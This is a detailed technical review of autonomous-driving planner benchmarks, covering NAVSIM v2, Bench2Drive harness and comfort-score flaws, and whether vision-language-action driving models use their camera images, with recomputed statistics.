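6. The software averages the second-stage grades, giving most weight to positions close to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first-stage grade.

The weight of a synthetic position at distance *d* from the end of the first plan is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1,$$

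after which the software rescales the weights to add up to 1. They fall off very quickly. Suppose the plan ends 1 m beyond a synthetic position in the middle of the lane. That position gets about 63% of the weight, its neighbours half a metre to either side get 18% each, and everything else gets almost nothing. With positions 5 m apart along the road, the nearest one can be 2.5 m from where the car really ended up. This gap bears out Gao and colleagues' objection to the pre-rendered views.

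Version 2 also replaces the replayed vehicles with IDM cars, and Cao and colleagues list this simple traffic as a limitation.

They keep a public leaderboard on navhard, a set of 450 difficult recorded moments and 5,462 synthetic ones. These are some of its results from March 2026:

| Planner | Drivable area, stage 1 / stage 2 | Progress, stage 1 / stage 2 | EPDMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant motion | 42.8 / 59.1 | 77.5 / 71.3 | 11.4 |
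| Blind network | 55.7 / 51.9 | 81.2 / 77.1 | 14.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 79.5 / 70.2 | 84.1 / 85.1 | 25.1 |
| ZTRS | 97.5 / 90.4 | 66.6 / 63.5 | 48.1 |
| DrivoR | 98.2 / 91.6 | 75.4 / 75.7 | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed (exact object data) | 98.8 / 90.6 | 100 / 100 | 56.6 |

The blind network now scores less than 3 points above constant motion, so version 2 has removed most of the credit the network earned on navtest. Scores are low across the table partly because version 2 multiplies the scores from its two stages, so a planner that earns 60 in each stage ends up with about 36.

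Latent TransFuser's lower second-stage score comes mostly from being in unfamiliar positions, which the stage is meant to measure, rather than from synthetic images. Cao and colleagues tested this by running the planner on real and rendered images of the same recorded moments. It got worse at labeling the surrounding road and vehicles, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. At the shifted positions, the score dropped to 44.2.

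PDM-Closed leads this table, as it led nuPlan's closed-loop tests. Its progress grade is 100 because progress is measured against it, but it loses points on comfort. The four best camera planners on the leaderboard reach similar scores. They all make less progress in the first stage than the blind network, but gain their advantage by staying on the road and avoiding collisions. *FPD-Drive* later reported 58.1 on navhard.

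These results are comparable only under the full procedure. Some papers apply the EPDMS formula to navtest without a second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. Zhu and colleagues did this, clearly labelling it as rescoring, and the blind network scored 0.645, far from the 14.1 on navhard.

### Agreement with nuPlan's closed-loop score

To test whether its score predicts driving, the NAVSIM paper ran planners in nuPlan's simulator. The simulator has no camera images, so the 151 planners tested all received exact object data. Thirty-seven followed rules, including variants of the IDM planner and PDM-Closed, and the other 114 were versions of two learned designs with different inputs, sizes and amounts of training data. Every planner drove 396 closed-loop scenarios of 15 seconds each.

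PDMS agreed better with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did, across all planners and within each of the five planner types. Agreement improved when the closed-loop drives were shorter or when PDMS simulated a longer plan, up to eight seconds. Switching the simulated traffic from replayed to reactive made little difference.

This is good evidence against displacement error, but weaker evidence for PDMS than it appears, because *NAVSIM* describes PDMS as an efficient reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The two scores share most of their rules and use similar controllers and car models, so a plan that breaks a rule in one will usually break it in the other. PDM-Closed also chooses its plans with nearly the same formula. *NAVSIM* states that a high PDMS does not guarantee a high closed-loop score, and recommends also testing planners in CARLA.

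Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison for version 2 with 83 planners, all again given exact object data. They left out three of the new grades, for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, because nuPlan's closed-loop score has no equivalents for them.

| Offline test | Linear correlation with closed-loop score | Share of variation accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stage | 0.83 | about 70% |
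| Two stages | 0.89 | about 80% |

Average displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The first stage alone reached a correlation of 0.83, and adding the second raised it to 0.89. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers compared several values of σ² and several ways of combining the stages on these same planners and kept the settings that correlated best.

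The two-stage evaluation needs about 13 plans per scenario, while an eight-second drive in nuPlan needs 80. The synthetic images for a scene take one to two hours to prepare, but this is done only once. Using only a quarter of the synthetic positions still gave a correlation above 0.85.

Both studies test how well an offline score predicts results in another simulation. Cao and colleagues say they do not claim any correlation with real-vehicle performance.

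### Waymo's scaling laws

The strongest argument that ordinary open-loop error can predict driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) kept the network design fixed and changed only its size and the amount of training. They trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network takes five seconds of history, as a list of road users, lanes and traffic lights, and predicts how eight road users, including Waymo's car, will move over the next eleven seconds.

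As the computing spent on training rose, the prediction error on recordings fell along a smooth curve. The researchers then tested whether driving improved as well, in these steps:

1. They briefly retrained the networks to plan only for Waymo's car and gave them the route as an extra input.
2. They ran each one for 30 seconds per scenario in simulation. Some of the other road users replayed their recordings, and others were networks trained to imitate people, which could react.
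3. Ten times per second, the planner sampled 128 possible plans and chose one close to the average of the others, with an adjustable preference for plans that make more progress. The car followed it for a tenth of a second.
4. They counted a scenario as failed if the car got much further than the human had, got much less far, or caused a collision.

The number of failures fell steadily as training compute increased, following a curve of the same shape as the one for open-loop error. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

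Earlier studies had mostly compared planners with different designs, sizes and training objectives. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that these differences hid the relation between offline scores and driving, and that their simple design helped to reveal it. This is plausible, but they did not test other designs. Keeping the design fixed is probably not enough by itself, because Codevilla and colleagues found only a weak correlation in 2018 among steering networks that differed mainly in depth, data and training method.

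Three features of the Waymo test also make agreement more likely. First, two of the three kinds of failure are defined by how far the car drove compared with the human, which is close to what open-loop error already measures. Second, the researchers tuned the preference for progress separately for each network to give them all a similar driving style. This would hide some of the problem that Codevilla and colleagues found in 2019, when more training data made cars more likely to stop and stay stopped. Third, the open-loop measures are more forgiving than the L2 error on nuScenes. One of them counts only whichever of a network's twelve attempts is closest to the human's path.

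The result helps a company decide whether to train a bigger version of its existing planner. But most papers use these scores to compare unrelated planners on a leaderboard, and the result does not help with that.

### Eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

In 2026, Bosch researchers examined that harder case in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. They collected published results for camera-based planners and found eight with both a PDMS on navtest and a driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes.

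| Planner | No collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | PDMS | Bench2Drive driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
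| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

Rank correlation compares the order of the planners on two scores. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. PDMS and the driving score have a rank correlation of 0.90, and PDMS puts only three of the 28 pairs of planners in the wrong order. Among the separate grades, progress predicts the driving score best (0.83), followed by the drivable area (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and collisions (0.45).

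This is more convincing than the nuPlan comparisons in one respect. Bench2Drive has a different simulator, roads and scoring formula, so the agreement can't come from shared code. But the study has only eight planners. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.83 from eight points is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.97, and one of 0.45 with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.9. These ranges overlap too much for the study to establish that progress predicts driving better than collisions do.

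The collision grade also had little chance to predict driving well, because six of the eight planners score between 98.1 and 98.6. Three training runs of the same TransFuser varied between 97.7 and 98.0, so much of the planners' order on this grade could be chance. The Bosch researchers recognise that the grade has reached a ceiling. Its poor result is not evidence that avoiding collisions matters less than driving fast.

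They also propose a simpler score, NC × DAC × EP. Its rank correlation is exactly 0.90, the same as for PDMS, DAC × EP and DAC + EP. The sample is too small to choose between these formulas.

#### SafeDrive's drop in rank

SafeDrive causes two of the three wrongly ordered pairs. It has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision grades of the eight planners and ranks third on PDMS, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Without it, the rank correlation would rise from 0.45 to about 0.67 for the collision grade and to 0.96 for PDMS, so one planner accounts for much of the study's main findings.

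The study attributes the drop to excessive caution, saying that SafeDrive drives so carefully that Bench2Drive penalises it for being too slow, while PDMS barely does. Two facts in the same study contradict this. SafeDrive's progress grade is the third highest of the eight, above those of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both overtook it in the rankings. The driving scores also come from Bench2Drive's own protocol, which reports slow driving separately and, unlike the stricter CARLA protocol, does not lower the driving score for it.

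Chance is a simpler possible explanation. The study notes that the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by 7 points and VADv2 by 9. Differences in training data or in the size of the image-processing network could account for the rest of these gaps.

#### The L2 correlation, recomputed

For comparison, the study reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score across seven planners, using results from the stricter protocol. The correlation calculated from the study's own table is different. In the ranks below, 1 is the lowest value.

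| Planner | L2 error (m) | Driving score | Rank by L2 | Rank by driving score | Difference squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | 7 | 1 | 36 |

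The squared differences add up to 64, and for seven planners the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 64}{7\times(7^2-1)} = 1-\frac{384}{336}\approx -0.14 .$$

The corrected value is even closer to zero than the printed one, so it supports the study's conclusion more strongly. The weak correlation that remains comes from TCP. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, meaning that planners with larger errors tended to drive better.

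The study compares this with the 0.90 for PDMS, although the two numbers come from different sets of planners and different protocols. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both tables. PDMS ranks those three in the same order as the driving score, and L2 error ranks them in exactly the reverse order. This favours PDMS, but three planners are very weak evidence.

#### Results copied from papers

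The Bosch researchers took the scores from several papers and did not run the planners themselves. They tried to match configurations but acknowledge that the planners differ in image networks, sensors and training data. NAVSIM uses real images and Bench2Drive uses rendered ones, and Jia and colleagues trained their Bench2Drive entries on simulated clips. The correlation is therefore between scores from two trained versions of a design, not between one planner's NAVSIM score and its own driving. Bench2Drive is also an imperfect measure of driving, and its test software can affect the result.

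Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *S²Planner*, report a PDMS of 88.03 on navtest, but warn that this is not an unbiased test result because they used navtest scores to choose which version of their network to keep. Choosing a version this way could easily change the order of a leaderboard where WoTE and Hydra-NeXt are 0.3 points apart. Most papers give no such warning, so it is hard to know how many of the eight scores have the same problem.

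The study also misreports the Waymo result as showing that the relation between open-loop error and driving breaks down across different designs, but Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one. The 0.90 is the main evidence that a NAVSIM score can rank different camera planners by how they drive, and it applies to planners as they were when their papers came out. Many teams now train directly on PDMS, which could weaken the relation between score and driving.

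## What Bench2Drive's test software adds to a planner's score, 2024–2026

The study that found NAVSIM's score predictive used Bench2Drive's driving score to measure how well a planner drives, as do many recent papers on camera-based planners. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, and AD-MLP, the blind planner that did well on nuScenes, fails there. But a closed-loop score also depends on the test harness, the software that supplies a planner's inputs, converts its output into steering and pedal commands, and computes the score. In October 2026, a team from BMW and two universities reported that Bench2Drive's harness does part of the steering for some planners, and that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still.

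### Short routes and four measures

Before Bench2Drive, most researchers tested end-to-end planners in open loop. The rest, as Jia and colleagues describe, used fixed sets of CARLA routes such as Town05 Long and Longest6. Luck greatly affects scores on long routes. If a planner gets stuck at one of ten situations on a single route, it can score anything from 0 to 90, depending on which situation stops it. When each situation has its own route, the same planner averages at least 90 wherever it gets stuck.

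Bench2Drive has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of situation, spread over 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather. It also provides a common set of training data, so that a difference in score is more likely to reflect the planner than the data. Zimmerlin and colleagues call Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark because those data include the towns used in the test, so a high score doesn't show that a planner can handle unfamiliar roads. Some researchers add a second test to check this, such as Fail2Drive, which *BLUE* (2026) describes as 100 standard routes and 100 with rare situations.

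Bench2Drive reports four measures:

- **Driving score.** This uses the CARLA Leaderboard's formula.
- **Success rate.** The software reports the share of faultless routes for the whole benchmark and separately for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.
- **Efficiency.** At 20 evenly spaced points along the route, the software divides the car's speed by that of nearby traffic. A score of 100 means that the car keeps pace with traffic, and there is no upper limit.
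- **Comfort.** This is the share of one-second segments in which the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits taken from nuPlan.

The separate success rates show differences between planners that an average hides. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the planner of that name against earlier designs. Hydra-NeXt succeeded on 64% of overtaking routes, compared with 26% for DriveAdapter, but DriveAdapter led 57% to 50% on traffic signs.

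### Two protocols, two driving scores

Researchers can compute the driving score under CARLA's protocol or Bench2Drive's own. CARLA's protocol lowers the driving score when a planner drives much more slowly than nearby traffic. Bench2Drive's protocol counts slow driving only in the efficiency score and gives the planner more time to finish. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

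The change helps some planners far more than others, as the results that Li and colleagues collected show:

| Planner | Efficiency | Driving score, CARLA protocol | Driving score, Bench2Drive protocol | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydra-NeXt | 198 | 65.89 | 73.86 | 8.0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 187 | 52.80 | 59.95 | 7.2 |
| VAD | 158 | 39.42 | 42.35 | 2.9 |
| UniAD | 129 | 37.72 | 45.81 | 8.1 |
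| TCP, path version | 77 | 36.78 | 59.90 | 23.1 |
| DriveAdapter | 70 | 42.91 | 64.22 | 21.3 |
| ThinkTwice | 69 | 39.88 | 62.44 | 22.6 |
| TCP, control version | 56 | 18.63 | 30.47 | 11.8 |
| TCP | 54 | 23.63 | 40.70 | 17.1 |

The five planners that drive more slowly than the traffic score 12 to 23 points higher under Bench2Drive's protocol than under CARLA's, while the four faster ones score 3 to 8 points higher. Hydra-MDP drops from second under CARLA's protocol to fourth under Bench2Drive's, and UniAD and VAD swap places. Hydra-NeXt leads DriveAdapter by 23 points under CARLA's protocol and by less than 10 under Bench2Drive's. The abstract of the Hydra-NeXt paper gives only the larger figure.

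Whether slow driving is a fault or a separate quality is a matter of judgement, so neither protocol is wrong. But the choice of protocol can change a score by more than 20 points, so a score is hard to interpret if its protocol isn't named, and scores from different protocols can't be compared. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, most recent papers use Bench2Drive's own protocol.

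### When the controller ignores the planner

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines how Bench2Drive's default controller converts a planner's waypoints into driving commands. The controller computes one angle towards a point about 4 m ahead on the planner's path and another towards the target point, a route coordinate that the harness provides. It steers by the target point when that angle is smaller or when the car is far off its intended path.

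This rule was meant to reduce wobble on straight roads and help with sudden turn commands, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the planner in more than half of frames.

The drifting car from the first section shows the effect. Its waypoints always lead about 1° to the left. On a straight road the target point lies directly ahead, at 0°, and the controller uses the smaller angle, so it steers straight. The car would stay in the middle of its lane for the whole test, and the score would not reflect the planner's flaw.

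The rule can also make the driving worse. For example, a planner may detect a broken-down car and plan to swerve round it at an angle of 10° while the target point beyond it is still straight ahead. The controller then picks the smaller angle and steers towards the broken-down car.

To measure the effect, the team switched off the override and re-ran UniAD and VAD on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes that researchers use for quick tests. They also tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and steers towards the target point. These are the driving scores, with the number of routes completed without a fault in brackets:

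| Planner | Default harness | Override off | Override off, route points as in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 53.42 (3 of 10) | 19.76 (0) | 26.06 (1) |
| VAD | 52.37 (3 of 10) | 52.49 (3) | 59.32 (3) |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 (2 of 10) | – | – |

Without the override, UniAD loses almost two thirds of its score, while VAD's hardly changes. The two planners had looked equally good under the default harness, but only UniAD depended on the controller's steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD's planning stage makes little use of what its earlier stages detect, and suggest this as a possible explanation.

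The constant-speed car comes within 5 points of both planners. Its score is plausible because the routes are short and each penalty removes only a fraction of the score. A car that hits one vehicle and reaches the end of the route scores 60. The constant-speed car averaged about 36 points on the eight routes where it made a mistake, compared with 33 for UniAD and 32 for VAD on the seven routes where they did. The whole advantage of the two camera-based planners therefore comes from one more route without a mistake.

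### Route points that differ from those in training

The harness also affects what the planner receives. A CARLA route starts as a sparse list of coordinates, which the software fills in to form a path with a point about every metre. Each point carries a command such as "turn left", so the choice of point determines which command the planner gets.

In Bench2Drive's training data, the target point is a median of 4.94 m ahead of the car, and 90% of frames fall between 4.06 m and 6.60 m. During the test, the software thins out the path and gives the planner the next remaining point more than 4 m away. The target point therefore jumps by tens of metres when the car reaches it. The median distance to the point was 64.6 m for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD. In 13.7% of UniAD's frames, the point was behind the car.

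The commands therefore change at different places. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues give the example of a car that gets "turn right" too early and begins to turn, then gets "straight" when it reaches the junction. The car is then angled for a right turn but commanded to go straight, a combination that never occurs in the training data.

Their replacement follows the dense path and never moves backwards along it. At each step it picks the first point that is ahead of the car and at least 4.06 m away. They took this distance from the training data and fixed it before running any test, so they did not tune it to raise the scores. The median distance fell to about 6 m for both planners.

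With this change, UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. The team did not test the new route points with the default controller, so we don't know how they would affect the scores in other papers. The repair is also incomplete for VAD. The target point was behind the car in 12.7% of its frames, up from 0.6%, because the car had left its route and the route ran back behind it.

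### Ten routes and 220 routes

Each Dev10 route counts for a tenth of the total, so one collision or stuck car can move the average by several points. VAD's 7-point gain from the new route points could be chance, since driving scores on Bench2Drive can vary by about 5 points between runs even over all 220 routes. UniAD's 34-point loss is much too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

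Another paper by the same team, *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), supports this caution. It lists a baseline version of UniAD at 45.12 on the same ten routes, about 8 points below the 53.42 in the table above and also below the constant-speed car. Different training or settings may explain the gap.

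*Comfortably Stuck* also reports results for all 220 routes with both corrections applied. UniAD scores 37.58 and VAD 46.18, compared with published scores of 45.81 and 42.35 under the default harness. UniAD therefore keeps about 80% of its score on the full benchmark, compared with about half on the ten routes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues conclude from the ten routes that UniAD's standing on Bench2Drive is "largely an artifact of the harness". Their full-benchmark results support a weaker conclusion, that the harness added roughly 8 points to UniAD's score and wrongly put it ahead of VAD.

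This comparison has a weakness too, because the default scores come from earlier papers, not from new runs by the same team. But when the team re-ran the released versions of three other planners, the scores came within 3 points of the published ones. An 8-point drop is larger than that difference, but VAD's 4-point gain is close to it.

The steering override affects only planners that send their waypoints to the default controller. Of the eight planners in the study, only UniAD and VAD do. Both are old for the field and neither is near the top of the rankings, but most new planners cite them as baselines. The team recommends publishing the score without the override next to the default one, but its own paper on speed scoring does not do this. That paper introduces CLAP-AD, a replacement planning stage that raises UniAD to 74.29 and VAD to 75.04, and reports gains of 28.5 and 32.7 points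 over the default scores. Measured from the corrected scores, the gains would be 36.7 and 28.9, so UniAD would benefit more than VAD instead of less.

### A comfort score for standing still

nuPlan's comfort test checks six quantities, which are acceleration forwards and sideways, two measures of jerk, the rate of turn, and how quickly that rate changes. A 15-second drive passes only if every frame stays within every limit. Few longer drives would pass, so Bench2Drive cuts each route into one-second segments and counts the share that pass.

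A stationary car passes every comfort check. A car that drives for 5 seconds, then gets stuck and stands still for another 45, scores 90 even if all its driving fails the test, because 45 of its 50 segments count as comfortable. A car that drives the whole route in 30 seconds and passes on 12 segments scores 40.

Errors in the code made this worse by failing most of the segments in which a car was moving:

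- **Units.** nuPlan's limits on turning are in radians, and CARLA reports degrees. The code compares them directly, so a car turning at a gentle 10 degrees per second counts as turning at 10 radians per second, or more than one and a half full rotations.
- **Smoothing.** Simulated motion data are noisy, and nuPlan smooths them over 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk. Bench2Drive smooths over 0.35 seconds, so more of the noise counts as jerk. It also smooths each one-second segment separately, which creates false spikes at the edges.
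- **A missing step.** The code compares the rate of turn with the limit for how quickly that rate may change.
- **Sampling rate.** CARLA records 20 frames per second, but the code assumes 10. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues count this among the errors that exaggerate jerk. As they describe it, the effect should be the opposite, because dividing each change in acceleration by 0.1 seconds instead of 0.05 gives half the true jerk.

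The team re-ran eight planners on the 220 routes and computed comfort in three ways. They used Bench2Drive's original code, then the same method with the errors corrected. For the third, they divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length, roughly 1 to 2 m each, and calculated the share of driven stretches that passed. A car cannot raise this third score by standing still, because it covers no new stretches.

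| Planner | Driving score | Time standing still (%) | Comfort, original | Comfort, errors corrected | Comfort, by distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAD | 46.18 | 47.64 | 45.95 | 56.84 | 37.21 |
| UniAD | 37.58 | 45.67 | 39.28 | 79.06 | 72.93 |
| SimLingo | 87.68 | 32.16 | 31.71 | 36.80 | 25.86 |
| CaRL | 81.82 | 24.76 | 22.81 | 61.36 | 71.84 |
| PDM-Lite | 96.59 | 20.43 | 22.77 | 32.57 | 35.82 |
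| TFv6 | 94.47 | 19.83 | 19.58 | 25.97 | 29.20 |
| Orion | 75.33 | 23.07 | 14.76 | 70.24 | 75.98 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 7.08 | 7.75 | 23.50 | 50.28 |

For most planners, the original comfort score nearly equals the percentage of time spent standing still. The correlation between the two is 0.97. It falls to 0.66 when the errors are corrected and to 0.06 when comfort is computed by distance. As the team acknowledges, a correlation near zero is expected from a measure designed to ignore standing still, so it doesn't prove that the new score measures comfort well.

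A separate check compared comfort with efficiency, on the assumption that faster driving should usually be rougher. The distance-based comfort score fits that assumption, with a correlation of −0.69 with efficiency, while the original score has a weaker correlation of −0.41. Both figures are rough because they come from only eight planners.

The original comfort score also had a correlation of −0.73 with the driving score, which suggested that good driving is uncomfortable. Li and colleagues thought that Hydra-NeXt scored lower on comfort than TCP because it braked often in traffic. Hydra-NeXt may well brake often, but TCP also drove at about half the speed of the traffic, and the original comfort score probably rewarded it for time spent at a standstill. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used the distance-based score and accounted for speed, they found no sign that planners that drive better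 are less comfortable, though eight planners are too few to rule out a modest effect.

UniAD has the lowest driving score of the eight planners but ranks second for comfort, because the distance-based comfort score counts only the stretches a planner drove, even if it got stuck.

### How later papers use the scores

In the CLAP-AD paper, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues leave comfort out of their results. They raise two objections that would remain even if the code were corrected. nuPlan's limits come from ordinary human driving, while Bench2Drive's situations often call for hard braking or a sharp swerve. The test also treats a small excess over one limit the same as a violent one. Among twenty published planners, the control version of TCP has the highest original comfort score, 51.51, but its driving score is only 30.47.

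The team that dropped the score also found the fault, so its decision does not independently confirm the fault. Dropping the score did not obviously help CLAP-AD, whose two versions rank second and fourth for comfort among the seven planners with driving scores above 70. A few months earlier, other researchers were still describing the measure as a test of smooth driving, as *BLUE* does. Anyone who kept a frame-by-frame log of the car's motion can make the correction without a new simulation, and the team plans to release the code.

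A planner's efficiency score can rise without any change to its network. CLAP-AD grades seven possible speeds for safety, and a simple rule then picks one. When the rule was changed to always pick the fastest speed that counted as safe, the UniAD version's efficiency rose from 176 to 253, but its driving score fell from 74.29 to 69.53. Papers that mark higher efficiency as better therefore reward cars for driving at more than twice the speed of the traffic around them.

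The top driving scores are close to the maximum. TFv6, a camera and lidar planner from the TransFuser family, scores 94.70 and succeeds on 82% of routes. PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert with perfect perception, scores 96.59. Among planners trained on Bench2Drive's own data, SparseDriveV2 (89.15) and AlignDrive (89.07) lead.

TFv6 doesn't use the default controller, so the steering override can't explain its score. Its lead of about 46 points over the constant-speed car is also far larger than the differences between runs, but that car drove only the ten Dev10 routes, so the car's score on the full benchmark is unknown. TFv6 also receives route points, three at a time in the version used for CLAP-AD. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not check whether the points it gets in the test match those in its training data.

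## Whether driving models with language use their cameras, 2025–2026

Many research groups now build planners on large pretrained models that handle both images and text. In these vision-language-action models (VLAs), as Hu and colleagues describe them, the pretrained model processes camera images, instructions and often the ego state, and an added output stage turns the result into a path. Many VLAs write out their reasoning before producing a path, for example that the car ahead is stopping and the ego vehicle should slow down.

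Researchers had some reason to expect driving models with language to avoid the ego-state shortcut found on nuScenes. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025), the hope was that a model that must describe the scene before it plans would base its plan on the scene, and that people could check its reasoning. This assumes that the written reasoning determines the path. The prompt also usually contains the car's speed and recent positions as text, so the shortcut is still available.

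### Taking the images away

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, degraded the images given to a trained VLA, Impromptu-VLA, without retraining it. The model has 3 billion weights and receives one front-camera image at a time, plus text with the ego state and the previous three seconds of motion.

The study measured the model's L2 error on nuScenes and then ran the model in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that adds hazards to nuScenes scenes, such as a stationary car in the ego vehicle's path. Each scenario was run 30 times. A higher NeuroNCAP score means safer driving.

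| Images | nuScenes L2 error (m) | NeuroNCAP score | Collision rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Removed | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Replaced with random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| Image features shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

The images affect the model's driving, though the L2 error on nuScenes barely reflects this. Removing them adds only 2 cm to that error but lowers the closed-loop score by 15%. In one scenario, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had images but kept driving towards the car when it had none.

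The size of the effect is uncertain. Blurred images do more harm than no images, and shuffled image features give a better score than intact ones. He and colleagues suggest that shuffling makes the model more cautious, but the study gives no error ranges, so chance may account for some of these differences. The model also hits something in about three quarters of runs with clear images, so its driving has little room to get worse without them.

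*DriveAction* (2025) also found that GPT-4.1 needed visual information when choosing what a driver should do next in a test. Without vision and language information, it generally chose to stop and wait at traffic lights. These were selected examples, and the model wasn't driving.

### Whether the written reasoning determines the path

Song and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion weights, and withheld different inputs from each. The training set had 50,000 nuPlan examples, each pairing the human driver's path with reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote. GPT-4.1 could see that path and the true positions of other road users, so it was explaining a decision it had been given. The researchers tested the versions on 200 scenarios from each of the 14 scenario types in the nuPlan competition.

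| Version | Images | Written reasoning | Text about the car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | Yes | Yes | Speed, history, route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | Yes | No | Speed, history, route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning or images | No | No | Speed, history, route | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No history | Yes | Yes | Speed, route | 82.82 | 87.93 |
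| No history or ego state | Yes | Yes | Route | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| No text about the car | Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The blind version matches the full model. The same happened with LLaVA-1.6, another vision-language model.

The closed-loop result is less dramatic than it looks because these scores cover only three seconds, whereas nuPlan's usual closed-loop test lasts up to 15. Three seconds is probably too short for a blind car that starts in a safe position to get into a dangerous one. Over full-length drives, PDM-Open, which also gets no information about traffic, scored 50–54.

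The fall in the last three rows is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because any planner needs to know its speed and images from one moment don't show it. The model without any text about the car still scored 79 in closed loop, so it could get useful information from its images.

Tests on the finished model give stronger evidence. When Song and colleagues replaced the images with a contradictory scene, the full model still scored 92.36 in open loop and 92.27 in closed loop. They then replaced the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario before the model produced its path, and it scored 92.39 and 92.17. If the path depended on the reasoning, the wrong decision should have made the path worse.

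False motion data, by contrast, had a large effect. In one test, the researchers added a sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 m on average, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car. GPT-4o, which they had not trained for driving, moved its path by 2.55 m. When they mirrored the car's recent path, so that a left drift became a right drift, the model planned a path in the wrong direction in every sample they inspected, although its written reasoning still gave the correct direction.

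### Three explanations for ignoring the images

If a plan hardly changes when the images do, at least three things could be going on:

- The network may not extract the relevant information from the images, so it has no internal record of, say, a stopped car.
- The network may have that information but make little use of it when it generates a path.
- The test may contain few scenes where the information matters, so a planner that would use it has no occasion to.

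A test that blanks the cameras can give the same result in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better image processing would help in the first, a stronger link between images and path in the second, and a different benchmark in the third.

### Reading the car's own motion from video

Schäfer, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EgoDyn-Bench*, tested what models can extract from images. They asked more than 20 models 14,000 questions about the ego vehicle's motion, such as whether it was turning or braking, in 1,000 three-second clips, half from nuScenes and half simulated. The correct answers came from the vehicle's recorded movements.

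The main measure was balanced accuracy, which computes the share of correct answers separately for each possible answer and then averages them. A model therefore gains little by always giving the most common answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL, a general model with 8 billion weights:

| Input | Balanced accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Neither video nor motion data | 33.5 |
| One image | 37.0 |
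| Video (ten frames) | 38.9 |
| Video with the frames in random order | 39.0 |
| Motion summary as text, no video | 59.6 |
| Motion summary as text, with video | 54.7 |
| Detailed motion data as text, with video | 62.2 |

Video adds about 5 points over no input, and the order of the frames makes no difference, even though turning and braking are visible only as changes over time. The paper reports a 2.6-point gain from adding video to text, but the two results it compares use different kinds of text. With the same motion summary in both, adding video lowers the result by 5 points.

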